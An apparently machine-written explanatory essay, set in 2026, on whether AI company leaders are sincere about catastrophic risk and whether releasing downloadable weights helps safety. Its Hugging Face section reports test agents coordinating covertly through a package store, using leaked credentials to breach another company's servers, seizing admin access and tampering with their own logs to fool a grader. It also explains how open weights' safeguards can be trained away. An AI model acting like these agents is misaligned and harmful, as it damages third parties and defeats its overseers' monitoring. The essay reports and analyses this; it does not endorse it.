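# Whether AI company leaders mean what they say about safety, and whether opening their models would help

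## What the dispute is about

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, develop the most capable artificial intelligence models. They are known as frontier companies. Several of their leaders say the technology could lead to catastrophe, while they build it, sell it and raise money on its prospects. Anthropic and OpenAI have long mentioned this danger, as *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) points out, but in 2026 their warnings grew more dire and came with calls to slow down. Some critics treat the warnings as a business strategy. Others accept them and ask what a company that believed them would be willing to give up.

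On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued for slower development, committed his company to embedded evaluators (outside examiners with continuing, employee-like access to a company's models and training), and asked governments to require the same of every other frontier company. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. The same day Jake Gold, a software engineer, replied in *An open letter to Dario* (2026) that if Amodei meant what he said, he should open the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Gold also asked him to call for a law requiring companies to provide downloadable weights for any model they offer to the public. Anthropic would have to publish the weights of its Fable model on the day of release,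 and OpenAI would have to do the same for Astra. The law would not cover models that a company keeps for its own research.

The challenge combines two questions, whether AI company leaders are sincere about safety and whether opening their models would help. Gold takes Amodei's sincerity as given and argues only about the effects. Two days later, the economist Dean Baker (2026) questioned the leaders' sincerity in *The Big Whine*, writing that Musk, Altman and Amodei could shut their companies down if they really feared a catastrophe. But he also allowed that AI might conceivably do something immensely destructive, so his distrust of the men did not lead him to dismiss their warning. Alexander rejects the cynical explanations. None of these opinions about sincerity settles whether downloadable models would make anyone safer. A leader who gave up a fortune out of real fear could still put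 a dangerous tool into the wrong hands, and the danger could be real even if leaders talk it up to keep rivals out.

### Weights and what a holder can do with them

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs come close to what its developer wants. To produce each answer, a computer combines the user's words with the weights in a long series of calculations. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can therefore run the model. A hospital that downloads a model for free, for example, must still buy or rent the processors to run it. People in the field use "compute" to mean the chips and computing time that training and running a model require.

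Someone who holds a model's weights can run it privately, with no company reading the requests. They can also train it further, for instance on a hospital's own records, so that it does one job better. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander considers this the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, whereas a company only lets people use its service for a time and on its own terms.

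People who download a model's weights can also remove its safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop it from giving dangerous help, such as explaining how to grow a pathogen. Some safeguards are filters that run on the developer's servers, so people who download the weights never receive them. Others are refusals trained into the weights, which further training can gradually remove. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) adds that a malicious holder can introduce harmful capabilities the original model lacked, and can do all of this unseen.

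### From internal use to full open source

Companies have more than two choices about release. Each step outward discloses more and costs the developer some control.

| Form of release | What outsiders get | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Whatever the company chooses to publish about the model | Nothing, so long as the model stays contained and nobody steals it |
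| Paid or free service | The model's answers, one request at a time | Secrecy about what the model can do, and some protection against imitators |
| Downloadable weights | The model itself, to run, copy and alter | The power to monitor use, update filters, cut off a user or shut the model down |
| Full open source | The training data and code as well, enough to study and rebuild the model | The recipe |

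There are intermediate options, such as access for selected customers only. Zhang notes that Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release because of its abilities in cybersecurity. But the main difference is between offering a model as a service and letting people download it. A company that runs a service can later restrict access, but it cannot recall weights that people have copied. Both camps agree on this. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a public letter in favour of downloadable models, concedes that released weights pass beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. In Anthropic's reply, Amodei makes the same point as a reason for caution.

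The last step in the table gets less attention, partly because people often use "open source" loosely for any model they can download. Outsiders can use a model's weights to test what it does, but not to find out what material it learned from or how the developer trained it. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) argues that science and society need fully open models.

Even when a model is closed, other developers can copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. For example, a start-up might put a million questions to a rival's chatbot and train its own model on the replies. Distillation takes much less compute than training from scratch, which is why Amodei wants a crackdown on its industrial-scale use by Chinese companies. The open-weights letter defends distillation as a common and legitimate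 method but objects to unlawful extraction from closed models.

For the most part, only a company's own promises determine where on this range a dangerous model ends up. These voluntary commitments are public promises that no law enforces. The usual example is a frontier safety policy, in which a company promises to add specified protections or hold a model back if tests show it crossing some threshold, such as giving useful help with biological weapons. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count twelve companies that published or updated such policies in 2025, and note that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these practices into law. As Zhang remarks, it is unclear whether companies would keep their promises under commercial pressure.

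Binding rules are the obvious remedy, but critics warn of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they were meant to restrain. Gold expects that frontier companies would help write the rules because nobody else understands the technical details. Every incident would add a requirement, and none would ever be removed. A company with a large legal department could keep up, but a newcomer could not. For example, Anthropic might easily afford to host a permanent team of evaluators, while the同 requirement might ruin a firm of thirty people. Gold thinks this outcome is unavoidable for every rule Amodei has asked for. His prediction concerns laws that mostly do not exist yet, and it needs to be tested against the actual proposals.

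### Three dangers

Much of the disagreement comes from people having different dangers in mind when they talk about safety.

Misuse is when people intentionally use a model's skills to do harm, such as committing fraud, breaking into computer systems or, at worst, building a biological weapon. Developers try to prevent it with safeguards, monitoring and the power to cut off users, but they lose most of their control over these measures when they release a model's weights.

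Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot easily stop it. It can happen without anyone intending harm, and Bengio and colleagues class it under malfunctions, separately from malicious use. The effect of openness on this risk is harder to judge. Outsiders with the weights can look for faults that the developer missed, but if they find one, nobody can switch off every copy of the model.

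Concentration of power means that a few companies or states control AI and the money and influence it brings. A model can work exactly as intended and still add to this danger. The two camps worry about different holders of that power. The signatories of the open-weights letter worry about a handful of providers controlling a critical technology. Amodei most fears an authoritarian government with models stronger than America's. He considers it irrelevant whether such a government's models are open, since the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for its army alone.

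A proposal can reduce one danger and increase another. Two people may agree on every fact about a release and still disagree about whether it should happen, because one mainly fears corporate monopoly and the other mainly fears engineered viruses.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The clearest public case of lost control so far took place in July 2026, inside a company test. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software. The models worked as agents, acting by themselves over many steps, running commands and reading the results. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. To see the agents' full ability, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, but it meant to keep them off the open internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*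 (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. A research model that the company did not intend to release drove most of what followed.

The trouble had started in May, during training, when agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. Through the same store they reached the internet. One OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. When the store had an outage in early July, the people who dealt with it did not know what it meant; they rebuilt the store, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. On 10 July one of them shared working login credentials it had found exposed online for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next three days agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish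 reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups that OpenAI asked to investigate, counted 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 that joined the attack.

Accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face inferred from its logs that they were after the test's solutions. METR and Redwood, which could read the agents' written reasoning, found that the agents already had a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks. Nearly all of the agents' effort went into convincing the automatic scorer that they had earned the flags legitimately, including a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. But OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained a flag, so the intrusion could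 not have raised any agent's score.

Hugging Face's monitoring flagged the intrusion before OpenAI knew of it. Hugging Face staff shut the attack down, and on 16 July the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert inside OpenAI led its investigators to the agents, which had meanwhile gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The investigators connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, and OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

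The intrusion went deep but did modest harm. Hugging Face later found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with the test or a related one, according to findings quoted by the security specialist Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The agents also read some technical records of search queries and took internal credentials, and Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace keys. It found no tampering with the public models it hosts, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier nevertheless asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI.

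Both sides of the argument over openness can cite this incident. The model that did most of the damage was fully closed, and outsiders caught it before its owner did. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the services' safeguards blocked the requests because they were full of real attack code. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. But once OpenAI understood what had happened, it could quarantine the research model's weights, which no one could have done if the model had already been on thousands of computers. OpenAI also gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters, so companies can equip defenders without releasing weights to everybody. Hugging Face, which signed the open-weights letter and has an obvious interest in open models, wrote that its experience was not an argument against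 safeguards on commercial services.

### The employees' letter and the course of 2026

A week after OpenAI's admission, employees of the frontier companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask for a slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as something to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

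The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories included Amodei, his Anthropic colleague Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* records that both companies endorsed the statement. It is good evidence that the worry extends well beyond a few chief executives, but weaker evidence of what the companies would sacrifice, because it did not require them to change anything.

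The main events of the dispute in 2026 ran as follows.

- Summer: Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, entered the debate, and by 2 August Willison was citing it among the signs that AI had begun to speed up its own development.
- 24 July: Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies published the open-weights letter, which OpenAI signed later.
- 27 July: Anthropic replied that it had never sought a ban on open-weight models and wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable ones.
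- 28 July: Employees of the frontier companies published "Pacing the Frontier".
- August: Amodei and the investor Gavin Baker (not the economist Dean Baker) took up the argument with each other.
- Early September: Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew wide attention, and when the interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei that month whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon's concerns, according to So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*.
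- 12 September: Amodei published his pacing essay, to which he had added a second part by the time of Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, on 2 December.

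## Three views of the leaders' motives

Some people think AI leaders warn of catastrophe because doing so is profitable. Others think the leaders are afraid. A third group accepts that the fear is real but thinks it matters little, because no chief executive should decide how fast such a technology develops.

A person can believe in a danger and also profit from talking about it, so greed and fear can both be motives for a warning. Evidence about motives is only useful where the two would lead to different behaviour. For example, a warning issued ten years before a share sale, by someone who then had nothing to sell, is hard to explain as salesmanship, while one issued a month before the sale could come from either motive.

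### The warnings as strategy

Critics describe several ways in which a company could gain from alarm. The simplest is that warning about a product's dangers makes it sound powerful. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that a technology able to end civilisation can presumably handle a customer's emails. In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both hoping to sell shares to the public for the first time, at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and investors who pay that much want to hear that they are buying something of historic power. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, thinks the risks can be real and the warnings still be part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", and he does not accuse anyone of lying.

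Richard Seymour makes a similar case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He borrows the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who coined it for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Seymour does not doubt the good faith of Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, or of Evan Hubinger, who still works there and puts the chance of AI causing human extinction in the next decade above 10%. He thinks such people keep building the technology because of the risk, believing that if conscientious people like them held back, someone worse would build it. None of this requires anyone to fake their fears, because if investors give money to founders whose fears make the product sound momentous, the industry will fill up with founders who are sincerely afraid.

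Seymour also thinks the fear is mistaken, because he believes a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. That claim concerns the danger and has no bearing on the leaders' motives. A system without real goals could still do the kind of damage Hugging Face suffered.

If fear sells AI, most companies that sell AI or the hardware to make it should spread fear, and they have not. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AI reaching human level. When asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta answered "more hysterical". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train large models, calls the worries "made up", according to Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*. Fear may help a young company that needs outside money more than it helps an established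 one, so these examples count against the hype theory but do not disprove it.

A company that used danger as advertising would rather publicize a model too capable to release than a test that spilled into another company's servers while the company running it failed to notice for days. Sean O'Kane, an editor at the technology site TechCrunch, thinks the recent incidents look more like companies not fully controlling their models than like publicity, according to 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese account of a discussion among the site's editors. His colleague Kirsten Korosec thinks investors may reward the danger anyway, because they read it as a sign that a company is ahead.

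Another explanation is that talk of distant catastrophe distracts from harm that AI does now. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking. They chose to ask for more research rather than attack the findings directly, and other industries later copied them. AI executives do nearly the opposite by volunteering that their products may one day destroy civilisation. This makes discrimination or deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the makers can handle what they have made. Kayser-Bril notes that even the nuclear power industry always played down the chance of disaster.

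Kayser-Bril's main evidence is timing. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 discussed AI risks without mentioning the collapse of society. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives signed an open letter calling for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them stopped developing their own. At the time the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and politicians were talking about documented problems. By September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in May. Moments later she praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed, and months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act. Kayser-Bril adds that Musk had used the same trick before, promoting his imaginary "hyperloop" in 2013 to derail a high-speed railway in California. But he doubts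 that the executives planned this in a secret meeting, and thinks it more likely that they noticed the story worked and kept telling it.

The timing also has an innocent explanation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which gave people with no stake in the AI Act a reason to reconsider what AI might do. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the May warning as its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, and AI experts and public figures signed it alongside company heads.

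Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes the same complaint about 2026. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, she says that concern about existential risk has again drawn attention away from dangers that already exist, such as military AI, which she says is killing people.

Researchers who take extinction seriously do not seem to care less about everyday harms, though we would expect them to if the warnings distracted people in this way. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Over a third saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Yet false information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest among the worrying scenarios they rated, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme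 concern, and 71% said the same of AI worsening economic inequality. Shoker could still be right about the public debate, because newspaper space and parliamentary time are more limited than concern. But uncontrolled hacking, one of the supposedly neglected problems in the Associated Press report, is also the best evidence available to people who worry about loss of control.

Another explanation, from the Associated Press, is that caution wins public favour. Coxon's resignation gave the companies a chance to advertise their safety work and appear as careful market leaders, just when they needed new capital. Something similar had happened in the summer, when both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for stock listings within the same fortnight (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*). Anthropic told the Associated Press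 that it had been asking for regulation for several years. OpenAI said it had recently paused the training of its most advanced models.

A company that only wants to look careful will choose precautions that investors notice and that require little sacrifice. A company that is afraid should sometimes make real sacrifices, even when few people are watching. The pause might be one, depending on how long it lasted and what else OpenAI trained in the meantime. The listings suggest greed, but a leader who thinks that only a company at the frontier can influence the others would also need the money.

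Some people who share Anthropic's fears about AI are not persuaded by its careful image. In November the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that had organised the extinction warning, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed the "MisAnthropic Statement". The signatories believe Anthropic's warning that self-improving AI could escape human control, but they distrust the company and accuse it of racing to build such AI first while issuing that warning.

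According to Alexander, the most popular accusation is that the companies want regulatory capture. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, is one of the loudest voices saying that AI companies spread fear for this purpose. Asking for regulation isn't evidence either way, since a frightened leader would ask for it too. The evidence would have to come from the details of the rules. A company seeking capture would ask for rules that burdened newcomers more than itself, and would fight rules that restrained its own largest models.

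The accusers also have interests at stake. LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company that new rules might burden. Huang would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. David Sacks, who blames calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", is a venture capitalist and co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers. Trump, who calls the talk of danger a hoax that helps China, presides over an economy that owes much of its recent growth to AI. These interests don't make them wrong, but anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because he profits from them should discount Huang's reassurance about as much.

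In *Sam Altman says trust me* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, doesn't believe Altman's assurances or Huang's claim that corporations with trillions at stake will police themselves. He is not at all sure that AI will ever attack people on its own, but he wants federal regulation anyway, because OpenAI is short of cash and he expects it to compromise on safety to get more.

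### The concern as real

Alexander calls all the stories of a corporate plot "clearly false". He first argues that AI experts without ties to the big companies worry as much as the people inside them. His main evidence is the 2024 edition of Grace and colleagues' survey. It covered 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or something comparably bad, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

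In the version of the question that researchers quote most often, respondents give the probability that "future AI advances" will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, with no deadline. The answer also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs, so a headline that mentions only extinction overstates what the respondents said. In 2023 the median answer was 5%. The average was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers.

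People who are alarmed about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey, while others delete the email. This self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of around 50% to a similar question from a Harvard audience that had chosen to attend a talk on the subject. Only 15% of the people invited to the 2023 researcher survey took part. But AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which the survey's leader answers her critics, gives good reasons to think that self-selection did not produce the result. The invitation mentioned the future of AI progress but not risk. The organisers paid people to respond, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines, and so had no cause to promote, gave the same median answer of 5%.

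Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that the organisers invite "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how it would happen, and that other people use the results as a smokescreen. His complaint about the numbers seems fair, since nobody has a method for calculating a 10% chance of extinction and the survey's leader herself calls the answers rough guesses. But the accuracy of the guesses matters less to the question of motives than whether people without shares in Anthropic make similar ones.

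Other answers from 2023 fit Alexander's picture less well. More than half of the researchers who answered a question about other people's fears thought these came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research, though Grace and colleagues suggest that these respondents may have been thinking of the general public. Asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower and 39% chose faster. Many researchers therefore thought the danger serious but did not want the slower progress that the company leaders now ask for. Opinion may have changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though it may have reached different people.

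Alexander's phrase "just as concerned" is probably too strong. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers a single decade, while the survey gave its respondents no time limit. AI Impacts found medians of at least 5% in both industry and academia, but the two medians may have differed. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting events, are also far less worried than AI experts. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. Academics also gain grants and attention, if not shares, when their subject seems momentous.

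The argument holds even if outsiders are not exactly as worried, as long as many informed people who would earn nothing from a stock listing are worried too. The 2024 survey alone includes hundreds of them. Alexander adds two famous examples, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and began campaigning about the danger in 2023. He describes both as unaffiliated with a major AI company, though Hinton worked at Google until he resigned to speak out.

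The leaders' early statements are harder for the cynics to explain. In October 2013, Amodei discussed the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity in a debate with several people, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to write about the danger. Amodei did not work in technology at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In July 2017, he said on the podcast *80,000 Hours* that his work at OpenAI was mainly on safety. He feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and he hoped to get them to cooperate.

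That year he also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested a coalition of AI developers that would eventually coordinate with an international body resembling NATO. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

The 2017 evidence is more useful here than the 2013 evidence. It shows that Amodei was already pursuing the remedy he proposes now, an agreement among rivals to hold back, four years before he had a company to protect. This makes it less likely that he proposes pacing as a way to help Anthropic.

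Altman's record is harder to interpret. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023, when ChatGPT was a huge commercial success, he said he did not think humanity would go extinct. By September 2026, with a stock listing in prospect, he was again calling the most advanced models dangerous. He may have changed his mind twice. A cynic would say he adjusts his message to the market, but if alarm is good advertising, it should have worked in 2023 as well, so the hype theory does not explain the changes.

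A leader who worried about AI early on may also have deceived himself later. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people reach a conclusion because they want it to be true, usually without noticing. Amodei believes both that powerful AI is very dangerous and that he ought to be building it. His worries in 2013 cannot have come from his stake in Anthropic, but that rules out this motive only for his belief about the danger. His belief that he should build it made him rich, so it could still be a product of motivated reasoning.

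Fear of what someone else might do with AI has been a reason to start AI companies before. As Seymour recounts in Jacobin, fear of AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to Google's DeepMind. Amodei later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic for a similar reason. Because this argument keeps leading to a profitable conclusion, it deserves more checking than usual, though people can make it honestly and may even be right.

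People who left the companies provide a stronger test of sincerity than people who stayed. Economists use the term "costly signal" for an act that an insincere person would lose too much by imitating. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he risked losing $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions too, according to Alexander. It is unlikely that either was trying to raise the price of shares he was prepared to lose. Paul Christiano, who worked on safety with Amodei at OpenAI, left in 2021 to found a research nonprofit. In September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

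These departures are good evidence of real fear inside the companies. They are weaker evidence about the chief executives, who have not made that sacrifice. Coxon's testimony provides some evidence about them. In posts that appear in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the predictions of disaster were "not a marketing stunt". If anything, he added, many executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press, while he hears the same people express fear. If that is accurate, the public warnings understate what the leaders believe. Coxon is only one witness, but he had just accused his former employers of recklessness and had little reason to flatter them.

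Finally, Alexander argues that the plots, if real, would be "incredibly dumb". This argument has some merit. The warnings set the companies against a president who could hurt them. They also frighten the public. Marcus cites a mid-September Politico poll in which nearly two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. A company trying to put its product in every office and home would not normally want its customers to believe that. O'Kane joked that Anthropic's lawyers would have to tell investors that the technology might wipe out humanity, with serious consequences for the business.

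Still, the plan is foolish only if it fails. If Kayser-Bril is right about Europe, talk of extinction helped the companies get a weaker law, and if Korosec is right about investors, it raises their share price. The argument also works only against a deliberate plot, which Serazio and Seymour do not allege. On their account, the leaders can be sincere and still benefit, so no evidence of sincerity can rule that out.

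### Who should decide

Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he writes, but won't say the same of Altman or Musk. Still, he thinks Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern about safety, and writes that he is "not worried enough to delay going public". In September Anthropic was winning the AI race, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to tell investors about a potential market of more than $30 trillion.

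Karpf's main objection to the pacing essay is that all of its proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them as soon as they get in its way. His example is embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside some banks. But banks have supervisors because the government requires it and can impose ruinous fines. Karpf also objects that if the evaluators earn as much as Anthropic's own engineers, the money will come from people with a large stake in the company, and if they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for a job there. He expects something like the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books while relying partly on its fees. He would rather see the Federal Trade Commission enforce rules aggressively and hold the companies liable for the harm they cause.

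Karpf's objection to letting the companies police themselves holds even if Amodei is sincere, because a sincere chief executive can retire, lose a fight with his board or gradually change his mind. But unless the government does more, refusing to let the companies police themselves may mean that nobody polices them. Trump has shown little interest in regulating AI, and the small federal agency that evaluates some of the companies' models began as a place for them to submit models voluntarily.

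Coxon came to a harsher conclusion. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in making a model. When he resigned on 8 September, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". His complaint was that his colleagues sincerely believed in the danger and carried on anyway. He wanted a pause in development to keep superhuman systems under their makers' control, but the companies used the attention to talk about their own safety work.

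Many colleagues who stayed would say that no company can stop alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually had 1,386 signatories, says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down by itself. If so, replacing a greedy leader with a frightened one might change less than people hope.

What Coxon did is known in this debate as SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Under SURA, people who think their employer is recklessly building a world-ending technology should quit at once and explain why to the media and governments. Alexander opposes this in a separate essay, "Against SURA", and wants to leave room for what he calls plan C. Under that plan, the safety-minded companies race to get as far ahead of the careless ones as they can, then agree to pause just before AI becomes truly dangerous. They use their lead to make one system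 safe, and release it at the last moment before the others catch up.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He compares plan C with a cruder plan, popular among some American technologists, to build powerful AI first and dominate everyone else. He grants that the tone differs greatly and that Alexander's version is a careful attempt to do right under bad incentives. But he considers the two plans "functionally" the same, because the argument for each is that AI is dangerous and we are the good people, so we must build it faster than the bad people.

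Buterin uses Alexander's earlier writing against him. In the 2010s Alexander praised logical debate as an asymmetric weapon, meaning one that works better for people who are right. Violence is symmetric because it works equally well for either side. Buterin thinks plan C fails this test because anyone convinced of their own good intentions can adopt it, including people who are mistaken about themselves, and in most conflicts both sides are convinced. If every developer that considers itself the safest starts racing, they will create the race they all say they fear. Buterin says he has only medium confidence in any of this.

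He may overstate the similarity, because the plans differ at one step, when the leading company must decide how to use its lead. A selfish leader would use it to get further ahead, while a sincere one would stop and use the time to work on safety. All of plan C's benefits depend on that decision. Nobody has had to make it yet, and it would be hardest to make when the lead was worth the most. Until then, the well-meant race and the selfish one look much alike from outside, and the best available clue to how a company would behave is how well it has kept its smaller promises.

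## Whether the companies have kept their safety promises

A kept promise is good evidence about a company only if the company had to give something up to keep it. Companies have their own reasons to test their products, so keeping a promise to run tests is little evidence of what they would do when caution and profit conflict.

### How an act can reveal an intention

The researchers who gave up shares to leave OpenAI and Anthropic sent costly signals, because few people would sacrifice millions over a fear they did not feel. Companies can also send costly signals, which are stronger evidence of sincerity when fewer insincere companies would have done the same.

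The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are 200 AI leaders. Half sincerely care about safety, half only pretend to, and an observer cannot tell them apart. A speech about the danger is easy to give, so 90% of the sincere leaders and 80% of the pretenders give one. The chance that a leader who gives the speech is sincere is therefore 90 out of 170, or 53%, barely above the 50% the observer started with. Now suppose that 40% of the sincere leaders would delay a profitable product for the sake of safety, but only 5% of the pretenders would. Of the 45 leaders who delay, 40 are sincere, or 89%. Of the 155 who do not delay, 60 are sincere, or 39%.

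An expensive act can also be weak evidence that a company cares about safety. A company may spend a lot to protect its model weights from theft, but a company with no interest in safety would protect such valuable property too.

In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They described four ways a signal can be costly. The examples in the right-hand column are not from the report.

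| Kind of cost | How the sender pays | What an AI company might do |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | It makes a public promise and loses reputation or support if it breaks it | Publish a policy of holding back any model that fails a safety test |
| Sunk costs | It pays at once and cannot get the money or time back | Delay a product that is ready to sell |
| Instalment costs | It commits itself to paying again and again in future | Host outside evaluators year after year |
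| Reducible costs | It pays at once but can earn some of the money back later | Fund research into how models work, which may also lead to better products |

One of the report's examples was Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar, to avoid setting off a rush. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and her praise for a competitor angered Altman. A few weeks later, the board briefly removed him.

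### The White House promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have outsiders attack their models in search of flaws, to share information about dangers, and to protect unreleased weights from theft. The promises were loosely worded, and nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept them. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so it might never have applied to a company whose models trailed the best available.

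In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked 16 companies against the eight promises. They used 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked for evidence in what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, took the top six places. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

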